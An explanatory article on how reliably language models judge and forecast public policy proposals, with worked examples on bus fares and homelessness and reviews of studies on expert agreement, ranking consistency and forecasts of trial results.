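# Language models as judges of public policy proposals: how reliable they are

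## How a language model is asked to judge a policy proposal

A public policy proposal is a plan for something a government or public body might do, such as a draft law, a new benefit or a change to bus fares. Officials, charities and researchers have begun to ask language models whether a plan is good, which of several is best, or what is wrong with a draft. They do this partly to save time. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, a note from the British innovation foundation Nesta, says that policymakers increasingly use AI tools to get through large bodies of evidence faster.

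A language model is a computer program that developers train on a large amount of text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the model produces a reply word by word, using patterns from its training and any text the user supplied. A language model acts as a model judge when someone asks it to score, rank, compare or criticise a text that another person wrote.

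In an invented example, a city of 300,000 people is considering a proposal to make its buses free. The city would stop charging fares in January, lose 12 million euros a year in ticket income, and cover the loss by raising parking charges. The drafters expect fewer cars in the centre and easier journeys to work for people on low incomes.

### Four forms of judging

An official could put this proposal to a model in four ways:

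- A score: "Rate this proposal from 1 to 10."
- A choice between two: "Proposal A makes the buses free. Proposal B keeps the fares and runs twice as many buses. Which is better, or are they equal?"
- A ranking: "Put these four transport proposals in order, best first."
- Written criticism: "List the weaknesses of this draft and explain how to fix them."

Scoring takes only one request per proposal, but scores from different months or departments may not be comparable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on model judges, warns that single scores may miss small differences between two texts and may change when a different model does the judging. A 7 from last year's model may therefore not mean the same thing as a 7 from this year's.

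This should be less of a problem when the model chooses between two proposals, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 proposals to 1,225 for 50. A model's choice can also depend on which text comes first. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) therefore puts each pair to the judge in both orders and averages the results, which doubles the number of judgments. The official also can't learn from a choice or a ranking whether any of the proposals is worth adopting, because even the best one may be bad.

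Criticism is probably the most useful form of judgment for someone revising a draft, but it is also the hardest to check. A tester has to decide whether each comment is true and whether it matters, then look for problems the model missed.

Any of these requests can come with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge must score one by one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes levels of detail. A holistic question, such as "How good is this proposal, from 1 to 10?", calls for one overall judgment. An analytic rubric calls for separate scores, say from 1 to 5 each for the cost estimate and the evidence on traffic. At the finest level, each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the proposal state who will pay?" Scoring criteria separately lets a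 reader see where a proposal lost points.

Adding up the points can produce a misleading total. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives a toy example in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores one that gets it right, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing and every criterion carries equal weight. Similarly, a draft of the bus proposal that never mentions the 12 million euros could earn enough points for its summary, timetable and neat layout to beat one that does. Overlapping criteria also distort the total, because they reward the same merit twice.

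A rubric also tends to make judges agree more, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. If the rubric rewards proposals that cut car traffic, judges will agree more on the bus proposal whether or not cutting traffic is the right test. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) makes this point about its own rubric, noting that closer agreement alone does not show whether judges have become more accurate or are just following the rubric.

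### Clear, effective, desirable

"Is this a good proposal?" mixes three questions, and a model judge may answer any of them.

A language model may be asked, among other things, whether a proposal is clear and complete. A city's proposal for free public transport, for example, should state who rides free, what the scheme costs, who pays, and which alternatives the city considered. A careful reader can check most of this from the text alone.

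A model may also be asked whether the policy would work. Free bus fares, for example, might fill the buses with people who used to walk or cycle, which would raise ridership without reducing traffic. The text of the proposal doesn't contain the answer, which depends on the city, including its distances, parking and residents' habits.

A model can also be asked whether the policy is desirable, given someone's values. People who accept the same forecast can disagree about this without any of them making a factual mistake. Suppose the forecast is 20 percent more bus trips, no change in traffic and more expensive parking. A resident who cares most about access to work for poor households may support the policy. A neighbour who thinks passengers should pay for their own journeys may oppose it, and a third person would rather spend the 12 million on night buses.

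Asking whether a proposal is well written can produce a completely different answer from asking whether the policy would work. A scheme described in a polished 40-page document can be less likely to succeed than one described in a rough one-page memo.

Some human reviewers are barred from judging a policy's merits. The United Kingdom's independent Regulatory Policy Committee examines the assessments that government departments write for proposed regulations, and its *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025) limits this scrutiny to the quality of evidence and analysis. Reviewers give a green or red rating on the rationale for acting, the range of options and the case for the preferred option. A red on any of these makes the overall rating red, so good marks elsewhere cannot make up for failing a criterion the committee considers essential. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) lists failure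 to explore doing nothing or to explore alternatives to regulation among the common reasons for a red rating. By that standard, the bus proposal could fail because its drafters never considered half-price fares, even if free fares were an excellent idea.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also limit their rubric scoring with language models to how far a proposal for governing AI addresses various objectives, leaving aside whether it would work or is desirable. The choice of criteria and weights still involves values, so the researchers state those choices openly and let users compare them with their own priorities.

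### Why there is no answer key

There is no list of correct answers for checking a model's judgement of whether a policy is good, as there is for checking its arithmetic. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) makes a strong version of this case, arguing that policies that respond to social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false" because a society with many different values has no undisputed public good to measure them against.

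Whether a policy proposal is good overall has no correct answer, because each reader weighs its parts differently. Some of those parts do have correct answers. For a proposal to end bus fares, these include whether the draft names a source of money and whether bus trips rose after the change. Whether trips rose because of the change is harder to judge, since nobody can observe the same city in the same year with fares still in place.

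Vague questions add to the difficulty. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable, either because the criterion is ambiguous or because the raters disagree on principle. "Rate this proposal from 1 to 10" is indeterminate in both ways. One expert may take it to mean "well argued" and another "worth doing", and an expert who thinks both 5 and 7 are defensible still has to choose one.

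*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes policies on which people legitimately disagree because of their values from policies on which experts have reached a fairly stable consensus, and adds that even a consensus can change. Testers therefore lack a definitive answer key for checking how well a model judges, and they commonly use three substitutes: expert opinion, measured results, and consistency when irrelevant features change.

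### Expert opinion

The most direct substitute is to ask experts in the field and see how closely the model's judgments match theirs. Experts can address all three questions before anyone has tried the policy. But a match doesn't show that the experts were right. If transport planners share a mistaken belief about free buses, a model that repeats it will score well.

For rankings, a common measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones. Suppose an expert ranks four proposals A, B, C, D and a model ranks them B, A, C, D. Four proposals make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Expert and model put five of these in the same order and disagree only on AB. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by all pairs:

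tau = (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67

A tau of 0.67 is weak evidence with only four proposals, even though it sounds high. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.67 or better against the expert's, so a model that shuffled the proposals at random would do this well one time in six. Tau also counts every swapped pair equally, wherever it falls in the ranking. Here the model swapped the top two, so a city with money for one project would fund A on the expert's advice and B on the model's.

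For verdicts such as "approve" or "reject", the obvious measure is the share of proposals on which two judges agree. It flatters judges who approve nearly everything. If an expert approves 80% of proposals, a model that approves every one without reading it will agree with the expert 80% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give. Take two judges who each approve 80% of proposals and agree on 80% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance alone gives 68%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was available:

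kappa = (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The model that approves everything gets 0.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every proposal passes. If both judges approve 95% of proposals and agree on 94%, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5% and kappa is 0.37. That is about the same as before, although the judges now differ on 6 proposals in 100 instead of 20. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of models as sources of political information, reports a second coefficient alongside kappa for this reason. Kappa is also hard to interpret without the approval rates.

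Readers need to know how closely the experts agree with one another to interpret either number. If a model reaches a kappa of 0.4 with an expert, and two experts also reach 0.4 with each other, the model does about as well as a second expert would. If the two experts reach 0.8, the model does far worse than a second expert. If they reach 0.1, the experts hardly share a view for the model to match.

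Many tests skip this step and treat the average of the experts' scores as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "ground-truth illusion". The average of 3 and 9 is 6, a score that no expert gave and perhaps none would defend. Averaging can also favour the model. An average smooths out the quirks of individual experts, so it is easier to match than any one of them, and it is unfair to compare the model's agreement with the average to the experts' agreement with each other. The paper instead compares each expert with the pooled view of the others, so that with five experts, each is compared with the other four. This shows how well a human does at the task the model faces.

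If a tester picks out proposals because a panel of experts disagreed about them most, those same experts are bound to score poorly, and the model may look better than they do only because of how the tester chose the proposals.

### Measured results

A test against outcomes measures how well the model predicts what a policy would do. The model usually has to predict a treatment effect, the change in an outcome that a policy causes, which researchers estimate by comparing people who received the policy with people who did not. For example, the bus company might give free passes to 2,000 residents chosen by lottery and compare their trips with those of 2,000 residents who lost the draw. If a model had forecast the difference beforehand, researchers could measure its error without relying on expert opinion.

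Expert ratings and outcomes can disagree, so a model may do well when compared with one and badly when compared with the other. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) treats them as separate measures in school teaching, where one can compare a model's rating of a lesson either with trained observers' ratings or with how much the pupils went on to learn.

But outcomes exist only for policies that someone has tried and measured, and these may differ from the ones an official is now considering. A free-fare lottery for 4,000 people shows little about what happens when a whole city rides free and the buses are full. If the results were published before the model's training ended, the model may be reproducing them instead of forecasting. A trial also can't settle whether the gain was worth 12 million euros.

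A forecast is more useful if it comes with an honest estimate of its uncertainty. Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. Suppose a model forecasts that free fares will raise bus trips by 20 percent, with an 80% interval from 5 to 40 percent. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) builds such intervals from two numbers that the model supplies, the 10th and 90th percentiles. The result has a one-in-ten chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the 90th, which leaves an 80% chance that it falls between them.

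The result from one city isn't enough to tell whether the interval was well calibrated. A rise of 45 percent would fall outside it, but that should happen with an 80 percent interval one time in five. Over 100 such forecasts, about 80 results should fall inside their intervals. If only 50 do, the model is overconfident. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, for intervals that contain the truth less often than the stated rate. A model could also get exactly 80 right by giving extremely wide intervals for 80 proposals and extremely narrow ones for the other 20, but those intervals would be useless for planning something like a bus service.

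### Consistency when irrelevant features change

The remaining substitute is to change something that should not matter, such as the wording, the language or the author's name, and ask the model to judge the same proposal again. This test requires neither experts nor outcomes. If the bus proposal scores 8 under one party's name and 6 under another's, the tester knows that at least one of the scores is wrong, even without knowing the right score. Models can also give different answers to an identical request, so the tester has to repeat each version several times before attributing the difference to the name.

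A model can pass such a test without judging well. One that gives every proposal a 7, for example, is consistent but useless. *PolicyLLM* (2026), a project on how well models understand public policy, states that stability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgment. A useful second test is to change something that should matter, for instance by deleting the cost estimate, and see whether the score falls.

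Someone also has to decide which details are irrelevant. Which party is behind the bus proposal has no bearing on whether free fares reduce traffic, but which agency would run the scheme might matter if that agency has already failed at two similar projects.

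## Homelessness policies ranked by models and by local experts

Homelessness is a demanding subject for a model judge because people who work on it often disagree about what to do. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 170 decisions about homelessness and gave experts some of the same decisions. Forty decisions concern each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend in Indiana, and Macau), and the other 10 are general. Each decision describes a dilemma facing a non-profit organisation and offers four policies.

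The researchers wrote one Barcelona scenario by hand with local specialists, then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to generate others on the same pattern. Both groups reviewed the results for realism. Each policy also has tags from the capability approach, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's theory for judging a society by what its members are able to do and be. Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include life, bodily health, affiliation (living with others and having their respect) and practical reason (planning one's own life).

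### One decision in full

In the first Barcelona scenario, the city has received 24 million euros from a European recovery fund for urgent housing projects. Planners want to expand a programme that turns shipping containers into small flats. Critics would rather pay for permanent homes or help with rent, and neighbours fear rising property prices and the loss of community gardens. The non-profit has to recommend one of these:

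- Container flats: spend everything on 92 prefabricated flats at Plaça de les Glòries, ready within eighteen months. Rough sleepers with chronic illnesses get priority, and social workers stay on site for up to five years.
- Permanent flats: spend two-thirds on existing flats in neighbouring towns, with individual support for the tenants. The rest pays for guarantees to private landlords.
- Rent vouchers: issue 600 temporary vouchers pegged to 40% of median rent, together with job coaching.
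- A land trust: buy the disputed land for 50 permanent cooperative flats, with urban farms and cultural studios.

The container plan costs about 261,000 euros per flat and the land trust 480,000. The vouchers reach far more households but run out. The scenario omits the number of flats for the second option, so a judge can't compare its cost with the others. It also leaves out how tenants of earlier container flats fared. A judge has to fill these gaps with prior knowledge or guesses.

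The descriptions also include claims about how well the policies would work. The container option is described as stabilising residents' health and safety, as if this were certain, while the voucher option is described as depending on the private market to absorb the extra demand. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the options in the set, so a judge may be responding partly to how GPT-4.1 described a policy. Since all four options in a scenario usually have the same author, self-preference can't easily favour one of them. But the judge can only choose from the options GPT-4.1 generated, and a local expert might have wanted a fifth.

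### Agreement among the models

The six models were IBM's small Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1. The researchers told each model to act as an expert policymaker. In one task it picked a single policy, and in another it ranked all four. In both tasks, the model had to justify its answer briefly.

On the 160 city scenarios, most pairs of models picked the same policy 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Granite matched the others less often. Full rankings agreed less well, with an average Kendall's tau between 0.31 and 0.65 depending on the pair of models. This means two models put about four or five of the six pairs of options in the same order.

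The justifications were more alike than the rankings, scoring 0.71 to 0.84 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Le Coz and colleagues suggest that the models reason in similar terms but weigh the options differently. Some of the similarity probably arises because two texts about container flats in Barcelona share a subject even if they recommend different policies. An official who reads similar reasons from two models shouldn't assume that they would rank the options alike.

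Some of the disagreement between model families may come from a difference in prompts, because only the two GPT models received a prompt that took them through four steps, from summarising the dilemma to weighing pros and cons. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a choice is right, since they may share the same mistakes.

### Agreement with the experts

The paper's six experts, two each in Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, are scholars who work in or with non-profits on homelessness. They ranked the four policies in 10 scenarios about their own city and in the 10 general scenarios. The researchers told them that there was no single correct answer and that they should use their local knowledge and ethical judgment.

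The main results compare GPT-4.1 with one expert from Johannesburg and one from South Bend:

| Pair | Scenarios | Same first choice | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | Johannesburg | 50% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | South Bend | 60% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and Johannesburg expert | General | 20% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 and South Bend expert | General | 60% | 0.33 |
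| The two experts | General | 40% | 0.07 |

On the general scenarios, GPT-4.1 agreed with the South Bend expert more than the Johannesburg expert did. Its first choice matched an expert's 40% of the time, averaged over the two experts, and the experts matched each other at the same rate. The model seems to do about as well here as a second expert.

The sample is too small to support that. Each row covers only 10 scenarios, so 60% means six matches and 40% means four. Six matches out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The ranking results are no more reliable. If two judges ordered the options at random in 10 scenarios, their average tau would usually fall between -0.3 and 0.3. Four of the five values in the table are in that range, including the one for the two experts.

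A match on the first choice can also mislead, as the South Bend row shows. Two judges who agree on the best option necessarily agree on the three of the six pairs that include it. If GPT-4.1 and the expert had shared a first choice 60% of the time and ordered everything else at random, tau would have averaged about 0.23. The actual tau was 0.10, so beyond the first choice they agreed slightly less than chance would predict, though this too could be noise. Such disagreement would matter to a non-profit that couldn't get funding for its first choice and had to fall back on its second.

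The human comparison probably sets too low a standard, because the two experts work in different countries. When a scenario names no city, each may picture their own. Two experts from South Bend might agree much more closely about South Bend, which would make GPT-4.1's 0.10 look poor, but the table doesn't compare two experts from the same city. Le Coz and colleagues added rankings from a second local expert when they revised the paper in January 2026, but the limitations section still refers to only one expert per location.

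Naming the place in the prompt seems to bring models closer to the local expert's judgment. In Johannesburg, the four models from outside the GPT family generally matched the expert's first choice more often on local scenarios than on general ones, and more often still when the prompt told them to take the city into account. Officials can easily mention the city in a prompt, although the evidence that it helps comes from one expert.

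All six models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. A newer model might contain more information about Johannesburg, but its average match with the two experts' first choices in the general scenarios still could not exceed 70%. The experts shared a first choice in four of those ten scenarios, so a model could match both of them in those four and at most one of them in the other six.

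### What GPT-4.1 tended to choose

The experts' first choices were often policies tagged for practical reason and affiliation, such as skills training and peer support. GPT-4.1 more often chose policies tagged for life, bodily health and bodily integrity. In a South Bend scenario about people living in their vehicles, the expert preferred grants to help them move into permanent rooms, while GPT-4.1 preferred a monitored car park where they could sleep safely.

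Le Coz and colleagues describe this as a bias towards safety-first policies that can reach many people. The finding depends on tags that GPT-4.1 produced when it wrote the options, and one of the paper's main examples fits it badly. In a scenario about open drug use in Johannesburg, the expert's first choice was a surge in policing of minor offences. GPT-4.1 ranked this last and chose a supervised consumption site, where staff can respond to overdoses. Both choices put a form of safety first, since the expert's aims to protect public order and GPT-4.1's aims to keep people who use drugs alive.

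The result can't show whether GPT-4.1 and the expert expected different effects from the two policies or valued the same effects differently. Asking both to forecast the effects before choosing a policy would have separated these explanations.

### A simulated Barcelona

The researchers also tried to find out whose choices would work better. They took three Barcelona scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had different first choices, including the one about container flats, and ran both choices through a computer simulation of homelessness in the city.

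The simulation follows 80 artificial people hour by hour for about two months. Each has 14 needs, such as food, shelter and friendship, and picks from 11 actions, such as begging or going to a reception centre. A table of numbers sets how much each action satisfies each need. To introduce a policy, the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, read its description and adjust the table, typically by 0.01 to 0.03 per entry. They compared 10 runs with the policy to 10 runs without it.

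In the container scenario, the average score for belonging, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 under GPT-4.1's choice and fell by 0.036 under the expert's. In the second scenario, the results of the two choices never differed by more than 0.003. In the third, GPT-4.1's choice again did better, mostly on belonging and physical needs. Le Coz and colleagues conclude that the policies recommended by models could meet people's needs better.

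That conclusion is much too strong for this evidence. The simulation took each policy's effects from DeepSeek-R1, so its results mostly follow from one model's judgment. The 11 actions don't include moving into a flat, the main benefit of several of the Barcelona options. The simulation also covers only two months, which is too short to show the effect of homes that take eighteen months to build.

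### Ranking people instead of policies

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on deciding who gets housing places once a city has chosen its policy. It used records of St. Louis households from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the records confidential, the researchers used two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. The models compared households two at a time, and a statistical method turned the results into a ranking.

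The same model produced very different rankings from one run to the next. For single adults, the correlation between two runs was 0.25 for Llama and 0.48 for DeepSeek, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For young people, DeepSeek's two rankings were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03. Part of the difference may come from the method, since each run used a random 40% of the possible pairs of policies. Llama's and DeepSeek's rankings also differed.

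The models' rankings also didn't match the vulnerability questionnaire that St. Louis used to set priorities. Correlations with its scores ran from -0.20 to 0.22. The scores are an imperfect benchmark, and critics have accused the questionnaire of bias and of oversimplifying people's needs, so the researchers also checked which households had received intensive housing help. Among single adults, the questionnaire ranked a person who got help above one who didn't about 69% of the time. Llama did so about 62% of the time and DeepSeek about 52%, where chance would give 50%. For families and young people, no ranking got above 57%, including the questionnaire's.

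The prompt partly explains the poor match with official scores. It described services as depending on household need and available resources, but omitted the local rule that the most vulnerable come first. That omission also matters for larger models. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, the researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, only a prediction of how likely each household was to become homeless again. Seven of the eight tended to give the scarcer, more intensive help to the household at lower risk. This goes against the local rule, though one can defend it as putting help where it will succeed.

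Ranking people differs from ranking policies in three ways. A community has usually settled the criterion beforehand, so the judge applies a rule and has less room for its own values. The judge also has to order hundreds of similar cases from questionnaire answers, some of them blank, instead of comparing four described plans. And people in the same position have a claim to the same treatment. If a second run puts container flats below vouchers, the official can read both sets of reasons and reconsider, but a family moved down the queue may lose a home because of random variation that nobody notices.

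The weak St. Louis results therefore don't show that models are equally bad at comparing policies. The consistency checks still apply to those comparisons. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. A model's ranking may change when it is run again, or its choices within a single run may conflict, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can satisfy.

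To measure the second problem, the researchers count such circles and divide by the largest number possible:

consistency = 1 - (circles found / most circles possible)

Suppose a model compares the four Barcelona options in pairs. Four options form four groups of three, and at most two of those groups can be circular. If the model prefers containers to vouchers, vouchers to the land trust and the land trust to containers, but ranks permanent flats above all three, one group is circular out of a possible two, so the consistency is 0.5. The official should trust the model's first choice but not its order for the other three.

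The researchers tested three small models on the St. Louis households and on hospital emergency patients. Llama made the fewest circular comparisons in all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run, but it made the most circular comparisons in three of the four. A model can therefore produce stable rankings even when its comparisons contradict each other.

### Judging with a reference answer

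A model judge did much better when it had a reference answer to compare with. *PolicyLLM* includes PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on Chinese and American policy, some of which call for written answers. Models graded these answers from 0 to 5 against a reference answer that listed the key points. On a sample whose size the paper doesn't give, their scores correlated at 0.87 with those of doctoral candidates in public policy who used the same rubric. The two sets of scores differed by 0.42 points on average, and 94% of the models' scores were within one point of the expert's.

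The 94% is less impressive than it sounds. The paper lists model scores for 10 answers that the judges graded three times each, and a judge that gave every answer a 4 would have come within one point of eight of the ten averages. The correlation is better evidence, because a judge can't get a high correlation by giving every answer the same score.

A reference answer makes judging easier because someone else has already decided what a good answer contains, and the judge mostly has to compare two texts. One PolicyBench question describes a 2 million dollar disaster relief project with an 80% federal share and asks how much more a local government pays if costs rise by 1.91%. The rise is 38,200 dollars, and the local share is a fifth of that, or 7,640 dollars. The judge only has to check the number, and under the instructions a wrong one scores 0. When the answer is an explanation, the judge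 looks for each point listed in the reference and gives partial credit.

An official could use the same method for part of the Barcelona decision. A model could check a draft analysis of the container plan against a list of the costs and risks that any sound analysis should mention, such as the loss of the gardens. But such a list can't show which of the four policies is right until someone has decided what the city should value most.

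Model judges may also favor their own outputs, even when they score against a reference. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) used models to score policy recommendations this way, and the judges based on GPT-4 and Cohere's model gave higher scores to their own outputs. The paper treats this as a possible bias. GPT-4o may have deserved some of its advantage, since its recommendations did slightly better overall.

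Grading answers also differs from understanding policy. Four outside experts who could consult the policy texts correctly answered 88% of PolicyBench's questions on understanding a policy and 90% of those on applying one. The best model results in *PolicyLLM* were about 69% and 80%.

### Economists and citizens

Models have sometimes beaten experts on questions with a definite answer. In *EconCausal* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, three economists each answered ten questions per task under the same instructions as the models. On the first task, they scored lower than both groups of models in economics and finance. With 30 answers per task, one answer changes the economists' overall accuracy by more than three percentage points. The test also doesn't cover whether a policy is worth adopting.

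A larger test from November 2026 did ask models to choose between policies, but compared their choices with those of ordinary citizens. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) used 3,982 choices that Chilean adults made between pairs of policy proposals. Depending on the model and prompt, the models matched 53 to 61% of these choices, where a coin toss would match 50%. A simple prediction based on each proposal's popularity did better. The models were therefore poor stand-ins for the public, but this doesn't show that they chose worse policies, since the citizens were expressing preferences.

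## Model forecasts compared with the results of policy trials

In the homelessness study, GPT-4.1 and the experts ranked policies without having to forecast their effects. In November 2026 the economist Vivalt published a test of how well six models forecast the results of trials.

### From a trial plan to a forecast

Many economists register a trial before they run it. They describe in a public registry who will take part, what each group will receive and which outcomes they will measure. Such a plan describes an intervention in detail and leaves out the results, so it makes good material for a forecast. Vivalt turned the plans into a test in four steps:

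1. Find registered studies whose results first became public in 2026. This produced 39 usable papers from 100 candidates.
2. Have Claude Opus 5 write numerical questions from each plan without seeing the results, and have GPT-6 Astra review them. One question asks by how many percentage points a change in a shop's pricing would alter the share of visitors who buy something.
3. Match the questions to the numbers in the finished papers, again with the help of models. Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear counterpart. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.
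4. Give each model the plan and the questions, with no web access, and ask for an average forecast and a range.

Each model received only questions whose answers came out after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is 30 April 2026, so it received 862 questions from 21 papers. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 received all 1,459.

Some of the studies concern policies a government might adopt, such as school phone bans, help for job seekers and a ban on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Others are further from policy, such as an experiment on how to motivate online workers. Nearly all the studies assigned people to groups at random.

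### How large the errors were

GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies from person to person, and dividing a policy's effects by it puts effects on bus trips, test scores and wages on the same scale. Suppose residents in the free-pass lottery take an average of 10 bus trips a month, with a standard deviation of 8. If the pass adds 2 trips a month, its effect is 2 / 8 = 0.25 standard deviations. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.4 trips a month.

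When most effects are small, even forecasting zero for every policy will often produce small errors. Vivalt therefore compares the models with two simple rules, always predicting zero and predicting the average effect in the other papers. The second rule has an unfair advantage because it uses results that no forecaster could have had at the time.

The comparison uses the mean squared error. It squares each miss before averaging, so a miss of 0.3 counts nine times as much as a miss of 0.1. These are the results for the 862 newest questions, with every paper carrying equal weight:

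| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.035 |
| Always zero | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error is about half that of always predicting zero, but squaring exaggerates the difference. After taking square roots, the errors are 0.15 standard deviations for Astra and 0.20 for always predicting zero, or 1.2 and 1.6 bus trips a month, so Astra's error is about a quarter smaller.

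Some of the remaining error comes from chance variation in the trials. If a free pass truly adds 2 trips, the effect measured in a trial with 2,000 people in each group will usually be between 1.5 and 2.5, so even a perfect forecast would differ from the published figure. For 538 of the questions, Vivalt could estimate this noise and subtract it. Astra's squared error then falls to 0.015, compared with 0.032 for predicting the average result of the other papers and 0.038 for predicting zero.

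An official without a model would probably look up earlier trials of the same kind of programme and average them. Vivalt approximates this with an older collection covering 47 programme-outcome pairs, such as cash transfers and school enrolment. Predicting each trial from the others in its group gave a squared error of 0.035, once rescaled to effects of similar size. Astra's error was lower, at 0.021, but a gap this large would appear about 12% of the time if the two methods were equally accurate.

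The study also has no human forecasters answering the same questions. It argues, reasonably, that model forecasts only have to improve on the guesses officials would otherwise rely on, but it doesn't measure those guesses. An older paper, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), compared model and expert forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's forecasts.

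### Stated uncertainty

Each model in the 2026 test also supplied an 80% interval. For five of the six models, the interval contained the reported result 74.7 to 82.9% of the time, close to the 80% expected of a calibrated forecaster. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was 65.3%, so its intervals were too narrow.

Forecasts with wider intervals also tended to have larger errors, so the intervals can help a city decide which policies to test. If a model gives a narrow range for half-price fares and a very wide one for free fares, the city has a reason to spend its research money on a trial of free fares. Vivalt suggests something similar for economists choosing what to study.

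The forecasts also changed little when Vivalt sent the same requests again. The two sets correlated at 0.97 on average, far higher than for the small models that ranked St. Louis households. Prompting for relevant literature or for several scenarios did not consistently improve the forecasts.

### Leaks and other weaknesses

The models' errors would look too small if some results had reached their training data early, through a seminar abstract, a set of slides or a news story. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and dropped every paper that had one. Vivalt also told the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers but recalled results from some papers already excluded for early disclosure, so this check can detect at least some leaks. Vivalt then removed the papers each model had forecast best, one after another, up to about half the sample. Every model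 still forecast the remaining papers' results more accurately than their average did.

Five of the plans contained hints about the results because they described findings from a pilot, and the plan for a study of nursing home admissions reported racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in how homes had responded. Three papers with such pilots account for 611 of Astra's 862 questions. Without those three papers, Astra still did better than always predicting zero, with a squared error of 0.023 against 0.044. But all 862 questions come from only 21 papers, so the sample is much smaller than the number of questions suggests.

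The effect of using models to build the test is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions and was also the best forecaster. The reviewers who matched questions to results did not see the forecasts, and Astra's lead over the other recent models is small. Still, questions that a model rates as clear may also be easier for it to answer. A test that people wrote from the same plans would help to settle this.

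The registered trial plans in the sample are also usually far more exact than the policy proposals that officials deal with, and longer plans tended to produce better forecasts. A two-page memo on free buses might not specify who qualifies, for how long, or what counts as "more bus use". Officials would probably get a more useful forecast if they wrote out those details first.

Few of the trials found harmful effects, presumably because researchers seldom test a programme they expect to be harmful. Accurate forecasts of these trials are therefore weak evidence that a model would recognise a harmful policy.

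### Simulating the participants

A researcher can have a model play the participants instead of asking it for the effect directly. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4 for 70 American survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 people. They prompted the model to answer as a representative range of Americans would after seeing each version of the material. They used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the forecast.

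GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

However, the forecast effects were too large, and Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that they were around twice the real size. Forecasts can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three leaflets add 1, 2 and 3 bus trips a month and the model forecasts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every forecast is double the real number. A city using these forecasts would choose the right leaflet but expect twice as much extra ticket income as it would get.

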